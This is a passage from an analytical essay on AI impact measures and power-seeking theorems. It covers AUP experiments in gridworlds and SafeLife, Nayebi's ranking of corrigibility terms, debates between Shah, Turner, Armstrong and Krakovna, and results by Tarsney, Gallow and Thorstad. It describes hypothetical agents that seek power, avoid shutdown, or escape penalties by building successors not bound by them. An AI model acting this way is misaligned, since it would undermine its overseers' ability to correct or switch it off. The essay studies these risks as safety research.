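Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone with the starting-state baseline, which conflicts with Turner and colleagues' result. The penalty weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues could choose β values as high as 300, and Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state version also left the switch alone once λ was above 1.

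With a weight that high, the agent never finishes its task. In these worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal square, after which it can achieve no auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ, and any λ above 1 is enough to deter the agent.

The table doesn't show that random auxiliary goals work better than one goal per state. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and these two choices alone could explain both of its failures. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted absolute changes.

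They also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five random ones were enough in the crate world. They took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, the agent would probably need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to test both how well an agent does its task and how much else it disturbs. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and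 can create or destroy cells.

The agent's tasks were to build grey cells in marked areas or remove red ones. It received no reward for leaving the green cells alone. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

Random rewards for every state would have been too hard to learn in a world this size, so AUP used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect pictures of the grid. One neural network then learned to compress each picture into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward, and another learned to reconstruct the picture from that number as closely as possible. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward and then trained on its task with the penalty, whose weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

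| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

The comparison is with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained on the task reward alone. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce an agent's task reward, but the reward fell in only one of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards.

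The size of the benefit depended on which randomly generated levels the agent trained on. On the first task, side effects were 28 per cent of PPO's in the main experiment, but just over half of PPO's in a later set of runs with the same settings.

A cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP when the agent was removing red cells and when there were more green cells. Most of the tasks had no cells that changed unpredictably on their own, so this penalty was nearly the same as the researchers' own score. But the agent also earned less reward, and usually earned none where yellow cells appeared at random. It was penalized for moving a crate even if it could put it back, whereas AUP penalizes easily undone changes only slightly.

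### What random goals can detect

Whether a few random goals are enough to detect a loss depends on how many goals an action affects. Suppose each goal gives every outcome an independent random value and all the outcomes are equally easy to reach. If an action cuts off half of the outcomes, a random goal has an even chance of losing its best one, and the chance that none of five random goals does is 1 in 32. If the action cuts off one outcome in a hundred, the chance that no goal loses its best outcome is 95 per cent with five goals and 74 per cent with thirty.

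Random auxiliary goals are therefore good at detecting events with a large goal-independent part. They can easily miss a loss that matters to few goals, even if the designers' own goal is one of them. The result with five random goals suggests that wedging the crate in a corner has a large goal-independent part, as expected, since it cuts off every state in which the crate is somewhere else.

SafeLife provides weaker evidence because its auxiliary goal was not a random draw from all possible goals. A network learned the goal from pictures of the same levels, so the goal had to reflect something that varied in them. The researchers also tried a goal closer to a random draw, which weighted the parts of a blurred picture at random. This goal removed nearly half of the side effects in the task with yellow cells but achieved little in the other tasks.

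The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, although adding goals should have helped if one goal stood in for an average over many. Turner and colleagues were surprised and had no firm explanation. From their description of the setup, though, the extra goals seem to have used the same single number as the first, perhaps multiplied by a constant. If so, they were all the same goal, and the result is weak evidence about whether several different goals would do better.

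### Putting the penalty above the task

With a weighted penalty, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks a version of AUP above the task. The assistant's utility has five terms, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The gaps between the terms' weights are large enough that the task term cannot override the safety terms.

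For the last two terms, the condition is

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

where α₄ is the weight of the low-impact term, α₅ is the weight of the task, and the task's utility lies between −B and B. For the proof to work, |c| has to be the smallest penalty above zero that the assistant can incur. If B is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an assistant is to wait for human approval, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. It pursues its task only within those limits.

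This ordering removes the flexibility Krakovna and colleagues wanted in the omelette example. An assistant that can avoid the penalty by leaving the eggs alone will do so, no matter how good the omelette would be. Rohin Shah has turned this tension between safety and usefulness into a general objection.

Nayebi's penalty also measures something different from the original AUP. It compares the *expected auxiliary utility* of the state before and after an action:

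$$\frac{|m'_1 - m_1| + \dots + |m'_k - m_k|}{k}$$

Here k is the number of auxiliary utilities, $m_i$ is the average value of the i-th one under the assistant's beliefs about the state before the action, and $m'_i$ is the same average under its beliefs afterwards. Suppose the only auxiliary utility is 1 at the pond and 0 everywhere else. When the robot walks from home to the harbour, this utility is 0 before and after, so there is no penalty, even though the robot can no longer reach the pond. The Q-values in the original AUP would reflect that loss in full. Nayebi's version can do so only if the designers choose auxiliary utilities that depend on what is still possible. One of Nayebi's examples is such a utility, which is 1 when the off-switch would work and 0 when it wouldn't.

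For games with many rounds, Nayebi bounds the chance of a safety failure when the assistant has learned the five terms imperfectly. The weights alone can meet the conditions only if the assistant is very impatient. By the paper's formula, the discount factor γ must be below 1/3 even if the smallest penalty is 1, and below about 0.005 if it is 0.01. For more patient assistants, Nayebi relies on limiting the size of the rewards. An agent can avoid any of these penalties by building a successor that isn't subject to them, so Nayebi's guarantee also requires every sub-agent to inherit the same five terms.

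In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the penalty's Q-values with scores from any set of overseers and adjust the penalty's weight as harm occurs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for labelling an AI agent's actions by whether anyone can reverse them.

Like Nayebi's design, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a constraint before the agent's own objective, but its constraint concerns harm to those the agent affects. It contrasts this with the approach of Saisubramanian and colleagues, who put the task first and accept only a fixed loss in task performance to reduce side effects. It also points out that AUP protects the agent's *own* options. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) makes the same point about AUP and examines how to preserve a human supervisor's ability to intervene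 as a group of AI agents grows.

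## The objection that no useful measure is free of values

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that any impact measure can be objective, safe and useful at once. Objective means that the measure doesn't depend on human values, safe means that it rules out every catastrophic plan, and useful means that an agent under its penalty could still do things that people want done.

Shah's claim covers every possible measure. He told Turner that he believed it but hadn't proved it, and that his argument wasn't strong enough to convince everyone. He asked anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. In March 2019 he wrote more cautiously that the three properties were *hard* to combine, and that researchers working on impact measures had mostly aimed for the first two and neglected the third.

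Objectivity was one of sixteen properties on a list Turner drew up before *Reframing Impact*, and he had his own reasons for wanting it. The penalty is a safeguard in case the machine's goal is wrong, but if the penalty and the goal rely on the same picture of human values, one mistake can spoil both. Turner also thought a measure that reliably told good changes from bad ones would be as hard to build as a machine with the right goal, because one could use the measure to tell the machine to bring about the good changes.

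### The idle agent and the game of Go

Shah's simplest example is a penalty that rules out everything except inaction. Suppose the agent's task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. If every other plan carries a penalty of 2, each is worth at most −1, so the agent does nothing. The penalty doesn't depend on human values and is as safe as doing nothing, but it makes the agent useless.

According to Shah, this penalty met nearly every requirement on Turner's list. The possible exception was that a measure should be a "natural kind", resting on a crisp and universal concept. Shah wasn't sure the penalty failed that requirement, since it is natural enough to think that anything other than inaction has an impact. Turner said he might add a requirement that the agent can do things. The example shows that the list is incomplete and that a measure can have two of the three properties without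 the third, but it doesn't show that the three conflict.

If people had prized human superiority at Go so highly that losing it would be a catastrophe, then building AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe, even though it hardly affected anyone's ability to do anything else. A measure that ignores human values must give AlphaGo the same penalty in that hypothetical world as in ours. A penalty low enough to allow the program would make the measure unsafe in the hypothetical world, while one high enough to prevent it would deprive people in our world of a harmless program and presumably a lot of other useful ones.

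This argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on how the measure works. For almost any useful action, one can imagine values that would make it a catastrophe, and an objective measure can't take those values into account. But one can also imagine values that make *inaction* a catastrophe. Inaction would be a catastrophe even under the values people already have if an asteroid were approaching and only the agent could deflect it. If a measure had to be safe under all imaginable values, even a useless penalty that forbids every action would fail. So the argument needs to be limited to values that people have or might easily have had.

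Turner replied that people's goals are not like the one in the example. A low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, even if their only way to do so was to switch it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that people can recover from lesser harms. Shah agreed that the example was extreme and that people probably don't have goals of that form.

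Another commenter suggested that people might really have the goal of never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that anyone holds the goal in that form, because if "never" covers the past, it has already failed. In Turner's view, people want there to be as little suffering as possible. That may be right, but the difficulty remains, because an hour of extreme suffering is terrible even if everyone can afterwards do whatever they could do before. Turner accepted that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside the agent's own computations, and regarded this as a separate problem.

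They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Turner asked for a terrible scenario with a low objective impact and said he had yet to see one. Shah replied that he had usually looked for such cases himself without finding a convincing one, so their absence didn't reassure him. He wanted an argument that covered all possible cases. Turner warned that it is easy to mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "it can't be done". Shah's standard seems right for a safeguard against a machine that may find plans its designers never thought of. But his own claim is also about all possible cases, and he hasn't established it by that standard.

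### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019) gives a more everyday example in *Reversible changes*. A robot's quickest route runs through a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If the robot knocks the bucket into the pool as it runs past, can anyone undo the change?

If people only care about having a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket back in. Restoring the exact balance of salts would be hard, and recovering the same molecules would be impossible. Which of these matters depends on whether the water is ordinary, a mixture someone prepared for an industrial process, or the last bath water of somebody's adored late husband.

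Almost every action permanently closes off possibilities that some goal would value. If the robot always avoided the bucket for that reason, it would have to avoid every other such loss too, and so would do nothing, as in Shah's first example. Armstrong concludes that the robot has to know when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or even required, and that only human preferences distinguish these cases.

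Turner replied that the example rested on a mistaken idea of what a measure has to do. AUP isn't meant to measure how much each change matters to people. The robot would probably walk round the bucket, which does no harm, and more importantly, it doesn't take power away from people, so they can still get it to do what they want. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, thought the talk of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point, that a value-free measure can't distinguish a precious bucket from a worthless one. Turner called this a cogent summary and said the deeper disagreement was about what needs to be done.

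Two other commenters tried to distinguish the buckets without using human preferences. Michael Cohen pointed out that few goals depend on particular molecules, but many may depend on having the mixture. If the mixture is hard to make again, spilling it sets those goals back by roughly what it takes to replace it, so AUP should give a larger penalty for spilling it. Donald Hobson looked at later effects. Spilling the water makes a large physical difference if the wrong balance of salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, but not if someone was about to tip the water into the pool anyway.

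These proposals might protect the industrial mixture and the reactor, though neither commenter was sure that his would work. The loss of the bath water matters enormously to the widow and to almost nobody else. The proposals would not protect it, because it would be cheap to replace with chemically identical water and spilling it causes no explosion.

On the two-part account, the widow's loss has a large goal-relative part and a tiny goal-independent part, so a good measure of the goal-independent part should give a low number. Armstrong's example counts against using such a measure to protect everything people care about, but it gives no reason to doubt the distinction between the two parts.

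### Letting in some values

Krakovna suggested using weights to handle the bucket example. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, its designers can give the whole penalty a low weight compared with the task. They can also give different weights to the states or goals that the penalty protects.

Suppose it takes one step to refill the bucket and ten to restore the salts, and the discount rate is 0.9. Kicking the bucket then costs 0.1 for the goal of having some water, 0.65 for the goal of having the same salts and 1 for the goal of having the same molecules. The average loss depends on how much weight each goal has:

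| Choice of weights | Some water | Same salts | Same molecules | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Suited to an ordinary bucket | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Suited to the bath water | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

With equal weights, the penalty is 0.58 for both buckets, so no limit on the penalty would allow the robot to kick one but not the other. The other two sets of weights separate the buckets easily, but whoever chooses those weights must already know something about the widow.

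Krakovna thought the designers might not need to ask her, because the way people have arranged the world is evidence of what they want. A bucket that someone has kept covered on a shelf for years probably isn't ordinary. Krakovna thinks a measure may use some information about values, provided it needs less than a machine would need to learn human values in general. Armstrong said they then fully agreed. He thinks low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

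Krakovna largely agreed with Shah when she was a guest on AXRP, saying that a measure both value-agnostic and useful was "probably not possible", though she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She also didn't think it very important for a measure to be value-free, because designers can bring in preferences through the weights or through the way they describe the world. When they do, it becomes less clear why they need a separate impact measure. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but suggested that people would find a machine's objective easier to interpret if one part was explicitly about low impact.

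AUP is value-agnostic by design, but Turner thought it could still reflect people's values to some extent through their approval. If an action would make people switch the agent off, it reduces the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, and the penalty rises. Suppose again that the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, and that running forever is worth 250. If kicking over the bath water creates a 40 per cent chance that the widow will switch the robot off for good, the value falls to about 150, and the scaled penalty is about 0.4. Nobody would switch it off for kicking over an ordinary bucket, so the penalty for that would be close to zero.

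The robot can treat the two buckets differently even though its designers have never heard of the widow. But it has to predict her reaction, and she has to find out what happened and be able to reach the switch. Shah thought approval could capture a good part of what people want, but he worried that it depended too much on circumstances. Approval might discourage the agent from doing things people dislike, but it wouldn't let the agent stop an asteroid, even if the agent knew people wanted it to. Shah also argued that the more Turner relied on approval, the less value-agnostic AUP became, and he reminded Turner of his own warning about relying on values. Turner answered that nobody has to supply the agent with learned human values. That is true, but the safeguard still depends on the agent's forecast of what people will object to, and that forecast could be wrong too.

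### How far the objection reaches

Three claims that readers might draw from Turner's work are easy to confuse. The first is that impact, as people feel it, has a goal-relative part and a goal-independent part. The second is that one can measure the goal-independent part without using human values. The third is that a penalty based on such a measure would make an agent safe.

Shah's objection doesn't apply to the claim about how people feel, because that claim already refers to values. The impact on the widow is the change in how well she can get what *she* wants.

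The objection partly applies to the claim about measurement. In the town with the pond and the harbour, anyone can average attainable utility over random goals without asking the residents what they like. The real world has far more detail, and Krakovna expected most random goals there to be about things like the positions of air molecules. An agent that couldn't detect molecules would avoid this problem, but it might also fail to detect a poisonous gas. So designers can calculate the average without human values, but they probably need some idea of what people care about to choose a description of the world that makes the result useful.

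Daniel Filan raised a related difficulty with Krakovna on AXRP. A butterfly's wingbeat might change all of next year's weather, and someone might deliberately send a hurricane towards a city. Both change the world a great deal, and he asked how they differ except in how much people care. Hobson had suggested one value-free difference while discussing the bucket. His robot would be allowed to shuffle cards or stir the air, whatever the chance effects on the weather, but not to *knowably* affect large amounts of energy. That would rule out the deliberate hurricane, but it would also seem to rule out running a power station.

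The objection is strongest against the claim about safety, particularly if "safe" means that the measure prevents every catastrophe. Turner's aim was narrower. He mainly wanted to stop an agent from taking away people's power to correct it. By that standard, the measure doesn't fail if the agent spills the bath water, however much that hurts the widow. But Wei Dai, another critic, pointed out that if AUP is the only thing making an AI system safe, the system may still cause harms short of catastrophe, so people couldn't safely use it for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget.

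Turner later added a note to his list of sixteen properties saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures, and referred readers to *Reframing Impact*. He didn't say there that Shah had persuaded him. In the discussion of *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, he granted that low-impact AI couldn't do really ambitious things, at least for now, but said that this had little to do with why he studied impact. He was more interested in understanding power and why agents with different goals would seek it.

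His stated confidence at the end of the sequence follows the same pattern. He gave 95 per cent to his account of how people feel impacted, and 65 per cent to the claim that some version of AUP solves the problem of side effects for an extremely wide range of real tasks, if the agent is less capable than a human. He gave 25 per cent to the claim that there is a simple formula that prevents an agent's objective from leading to catastrophe.

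Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned whether high impact is the right thing to look for. He thought it more likely that the world would gradually become too fast and complicated for people to steer as they came to rely on AI systems for almost everything. People would also want those systems to do things with large effects, such as negotiating agreements and improving institutions, so he asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would have more objective impact than the intended ones. Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each agent could push the world in any direction, which might at least slow this loss of control.

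## Which goals are counted, and in what units

An asteroid strike matters to nearly all goals and the loss of one fishing spot matters to few, but "nearly all" has no meaning until someone decides how to count goals. The averages behind POWER depend on the weights someone chooses for those goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the maximum possible POWER. They then ask in what sense that state still offers less power than a state with choices left.

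### Rearranging the rewards

They compare each goal with its own rearrangements. One of the hotel guests must stay in room 1 forever, and another can settle in either room 2 or room 3. If a goal assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms, there are six ways to arrange them. The first guest does better only in the two arrangements that put the 3 in room 1. In the other four, the second guest can settle in the room with the 3.

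One can reach the same verdict without listing all six arrangements. Swapping the rewards of rooms 1 and 2 in any arrangement that favours the first guest puts the top reward in room 2, so the new arrangement favours the second guest. Two different arrangements never turn into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. Every arrangement that favours the first guest has its own partner that favours the second, so the second guest can't lose the vote. This argument works for any three rewards. If they are 1, 0 and 0, there are three arrangements, and the second guest wins two of them. If they are 1, 1 and 0, she wins one and ties the other two.

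The swap works because it turns the first guest's only future (room 1 every night) into one of the second guest's futures (room 2 every night). In Turner and colleagues' terms, the second guest's set of futures *contains a copy* of the first guest's. They prove that whenever swapping pairs of states produces such a copy, the state with the larger set of futures has at least as much POWER for most rearrangements. This holds for every discount rate and every goal distribution with bounded rewards.

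Rearranging a distribution means applying the same rearrangement to every goal in it. The distributions that result make up its *orbit*. "Most" means that in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the larger state more POWER as give it less. When the rewards are independent draws from a single range, rearranging them changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member, and that distribution must give the larger state at least as much POWER. Uniform rewards, for example, gave the two guests a POWER of 1/2 and 2/3. A distribution that rewards only the switched-off state belongs to a larger orbit. If an agent that stays on can settle in any of 999 other states, 999 distributions in that orbit give the agent more POWER when it stays on, and only the original gives it less.

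This still involves a choice of weights, because each rearrangement counts once in the vote, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier than others in practice. But weighting the rearrangements of each goal equally is a much weaker assumption than assigning a weight to every possible goal.

The theorem also compares only two states at a time, and a majority for each pair doesn't always mean a majority for the full ranking. Suppose three guests have one, two and three rooms to choose from, with no room shared, and six distinct rewards can be arranged in any order, one per room. The guest with three rooms does better than the guest with two in 3/5 of the arrangements, and the guest with two does better than the guest with one in 2/3. But the guest with three does best and the guest with one does worst in only 1/3 of them.

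### When the options don't match

The copy has to be exact, including its timing. If the second guest must sleep in the corridor for a night before she can use either room, no swap turns "room 1 every night" into "the corridor, then room 2 every night". The theorem then doesn't apply to a guest who cares when rewards arrive. One night in the corridor makes no difference to a guest who cares only about the long-run average reward. For this case, Turner and colleagues have a second theorem that compares only the patterns an agent can settle into.

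They expect this version to apply far more widely. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up on a single "game over" screen, while a player who turns the other way can still reach thousands of final patterns. So for most rearrangements of any reward function, the plan with the best long-run average reward avoids the ghost, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

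Small amounts of chance can also spoil the match. Suppose that one time in a hundred, a porter puts the second guest in the wrong one of her two rooms, and she has to stay there. She still wins two votes out of three if only one of the three rooms is good, but she loses two out of three if only one is bad. In that case she wins when the bad room is room 1. When it is room 2 or room 3, the first guest is certain of a good room and she has only a 99 per cent chance of one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their conditions hard to meet, and hoped for later results about sets of options that are almost similar.

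### Four senses of "more power"

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a reason to think that no theorem could completely fill the gap shown by the porter's mistakes.

Tarsney works with decision trees, in which a finite series of choices and chance events leads to one of a fixed list of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent's situation is the set of lotteries it can choose from. The agent maximises expected utility, but nobody knows its goal. Tarsney represents this ignorance as a probability distribution over utility functions. He assumes that all rearrangements of the utilities among the outcomes are equally likely, that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and that total indifference has zero probability. A result counts only if it holds for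 every distribution that meets these conditions.

He then defines four ways in which one situation can give an agent more power than another, and asks how likely such an agent is to choose the more powerful one:

| Relation | The more powerful situation offers | Chance that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | above one half |
| Interiority | lotteries that surround the other's on every side | 1 |
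| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | at least one half |
| Permuted interiority | lotteries that surround a relabelled copy on every side | above one half |

Permuted inclusion gives the weakest guarantee because the extra lotteries may not make a branch more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, one branch leads to a single lottery that gives three outcomes chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the branch with the pair has more power. But the two branches are equally likely to be chosen, because anyone who prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery and anyone with the opposite preference takes the other branch.

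The relations that involve no relabelling also classify events. If an event removes lotteries and adds none, no goal gains and some goals lose. If the lotteries that remain lie strictly inside the old set, every goal loses except total indifference. Such an event matters to nearly all goals in a sense that doesn't require a distribution over goals.

Counting the goals an event harms doesn't measure how much the event matters. Suppose an agent that could bring about any of three outcomes becomes slightly clumsy, so that one time in a hundred it gets one of the other two at random instead of the one it aimed for. Every goal that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes loses something, but if each outcome's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average loss is about 0.004. Losing one of the three outcomes harms only a third of all goals, but the average loss across all goals is over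 twenty times as large.

Tarsney applies the same relations to survival. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever the world does without it. He supposes, with some idealisation, that the agent could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Survival then offers every lottery that death does and more, and these usually surround death's lottery. But this holds only if outcomes are defined without regard to whether the agent is alive. Otherwise, death rules out every outcome in which the agent lives. The dead agent's lottery then lies on the edge of the possible lotteries, where nothing can surround it, and an agent whose only wish is to die loses nothing by dying.

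### Two lotteries that no ranking can settle

Many pairs of situations stand in none of the four relations, so a number that ranked all situations would be useful. Tarsney considers averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest chance the agent could give that set. But he proves that no complete ranking can predict, even weakly, what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The proof uses two situations, illustrated here with ten outcomes. Suppose two travel agents sell mystery trips to the same ten places. The first lets the customer strike one place off the list, then picks one of the other nine at random. The second puts twelve slips in a hat, three for a place the customer chooses and one for each of the others, and draws one.

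| Customer's goal | Strike one place off | Add two slips for one place |
|---|---|---|
| Nine places worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One place worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Customers who are easy to please choose the first travel agent to avoid the one place they would hate, while customers who are hard to please choose the second for a better chance of the one place they would love. In both groups, the exceptional place is equally likely to be any of the ten, so no place is favoured overall. (Tarsney's assumptions don't allow only two possible utility values, but distributions that satisfy them can come arbitrarily close to these cases.) The same reversal happens with three or more outcomes.

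POWER can rank the two offers only because it assumes a particular distribution over goals. If the values of the places are independent and uniform, the average result is 0.55 from the first travel agent and 0.57 from the second. If most customers were easy to please, the first would have the higher average. So if an event replaced the first offer with the second, its goal-independent part could be positive or negative depending on the distribution, even if the distribution treated all the places alike.

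Tarsney finds a firmer result for absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome for certain would be at least as well off as in any other situation, whatever its goal. *Near*-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But he suspects that this result has little bearing on a crowded world where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it is risky. Gaining or losing almost all power is therefore the clearest case of an event that matters under nearly every goal, though most of what happens to people in an ordinary week is not that extreme.

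### Drawing desires at random

A more definite distribution can give more definite answers, but those answers depend on the assumptions behind it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. The value Sia gives each possible world is independent of the values she gives the others, and values above the common average are as likely as values the same distance below it.

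Under these assumptions, Sia has no bias towards either act in a one-off choice between two. For any set of desires that favours one act, an equally likely set favours the other. We get this second set by reflecting every value about the average, so that she dislikes whatever she liked by the same amount.

Biases appear when an agent has more acts to choose from or makes choices in sequence. Gallow finds three: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. There is no similar bias towards survival, resources or technology as such.

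The bias towards later choices can arise even when any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. Suppose there are a hundred such plans with independent values, and 99 of them begin with buying a map. There is then a 99 per cent chance that the best plan begins with buying a map. But a plan with many later stages may also leave more to chance, which creates an opposing bias. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow admitted having no idea which bias would be stronger in a reader's example.

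An obvious objection is that the values of different worlds aren't independent. If two worlds differ only in that a leaf falls a second later in one of them, their values are still drawn separately, although hardly any real goal would distinguish between the two. Gallow replies by asking critics which distribution they would use instead. This is a fair question, and answering it requires assumptions about what agents want, which was the original difficulty.

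### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help with many of Gallow's goals, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth. Thorstad (2024) makes the same distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

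Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems with a wide variety of goals will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That argument depends on a claim about what agents will do and how much they will harm others in doing it, whereas the two-part account of impact depends only on a claim about what is useful to them. For example, almost anyone would benefit from finding money, even if almost nobody would steal it.

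This limits how far his five challenges apply. Two concern only behaviour. One is that the theorems establish something other than the pursuit of catastrophic power, and the other is that they leave out agents that understand and care about morality. A third, the "wise fool" problem, is that in these arguments an agent cunning enough to overpower humanity is modelled as a simple reward maximiser. None of these three affects whether an event leaves an agent better or worse placed to achieve its goals. The last two are that the theorems ignore what designers would choose and that the threats they describe may be easy to fix. These lead him to an example that is relevant to how one counts goals.

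In this example, Thorstad replaces the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so for most rearrangements of the rewards, the agent does best by going there. Thorstad sees a dilemma in this. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would instead notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

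With 98 sheep-counting states and independent uniform rewards, an agent in Dreamland has a POWER of about 0.99, compared with 0.67 for an agent that can choose between two ordinary rooms. If every goal instead gives all the sheep-counting states the same value, Dreamland's POWER falls to 0.5. But rearranging the rewards doesn't keep those values equal. It moves values from ordinary rooms into Dreamland, which produces goals that value being on the fortieth sheep very differently from being on the forty-first. The vote gives those goals the same weight as the rest. This is the same problem as the hundred fishing spots, except that it comes from the theorem's count of states rather than a designer's list.

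Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that rearrangements are "motivationally inert", meaning that how an agent would act if its values were rearranged tells us little about how it will act with the values it has. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only a quarter of the ways to rearrange these numbers put helping her first. This doesn't show that he is lucky to be helpful, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made most of the other arrangements very unlikely. He expects something similar of a highly capable AI system with reasonably good training.

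Turner and colleagues had already granted part of this when they wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, whose paper is partly a response to Gallow and Thorstad, doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

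Thorstad's point seems right about prediction. A count of rearrangements can show how widely an event would matter across possible goals, but predicting how many of the angler's neighbours the event will affect requires knowing something about them.

### Rewards in training

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems from agents that always find the best plan to a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. This answers part of the complaint about simple models. They also speculated that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an advanced system, and that most of these goals would lead it to seek power. Thorstad replied that this speculation goes well beyond what they had proved.

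Turner later warned, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, against treating a reward function as a trained system's goal. He argues that a reward in training doesn't express how good an outcome is. When a designer rewards a network for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens the computations that led the network to detect the rubbish and put it away. The network may end up with goals that involve rubbish, but those goals needn't include getting reward, and the size of the reward needn't match how much the network values anything. So the share of reward functions under which staying on is optimal isn't the probability that a trained system will want to stay on.

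The theorems are still true as mathematics. In the proofs, a reward function is just a list with one number for each state, and the results concern the best plans for such lists. The two-part account can use them in this form because it doesn't depend on how an agent came to have its goal. But given the caution, we can't justify a goal distribution by claiming that uniform weights on reward functions are realistic merely because training uses reward functions.

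### Fixing the units

People who count the same goals and weight them equally can still disagree about whether an event is good or bad on average if they measure utility on different scales. Suppose an event raises the attainable utility of goal A by 0.2 and lowers that of goal B by 0.1. The average change is +0.05, so the goal-independent part is a small benefit. If we instead multiply B's utilities by three, B's loss becomes 0.3, the average becomes −0.05, and the same event is a small harm. This rescaling would not change how anyone with goal B acts. As in Kreps's sum, tripling B's scale has the same effect as tripling its weight.

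We therefore need a rule for setting the scale, and different rules give different answers. Suppose that, in the original units, A ranges from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best) and rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while B ranges from 0 to 0.4 and falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

| Rule | Change for A | Change for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| B on a scale three times larger | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
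| Worst outcome is 0, best is 1 | +0.2 | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| Change as a share of the value before | +0.4 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Count each gain as 1 and each loss as −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

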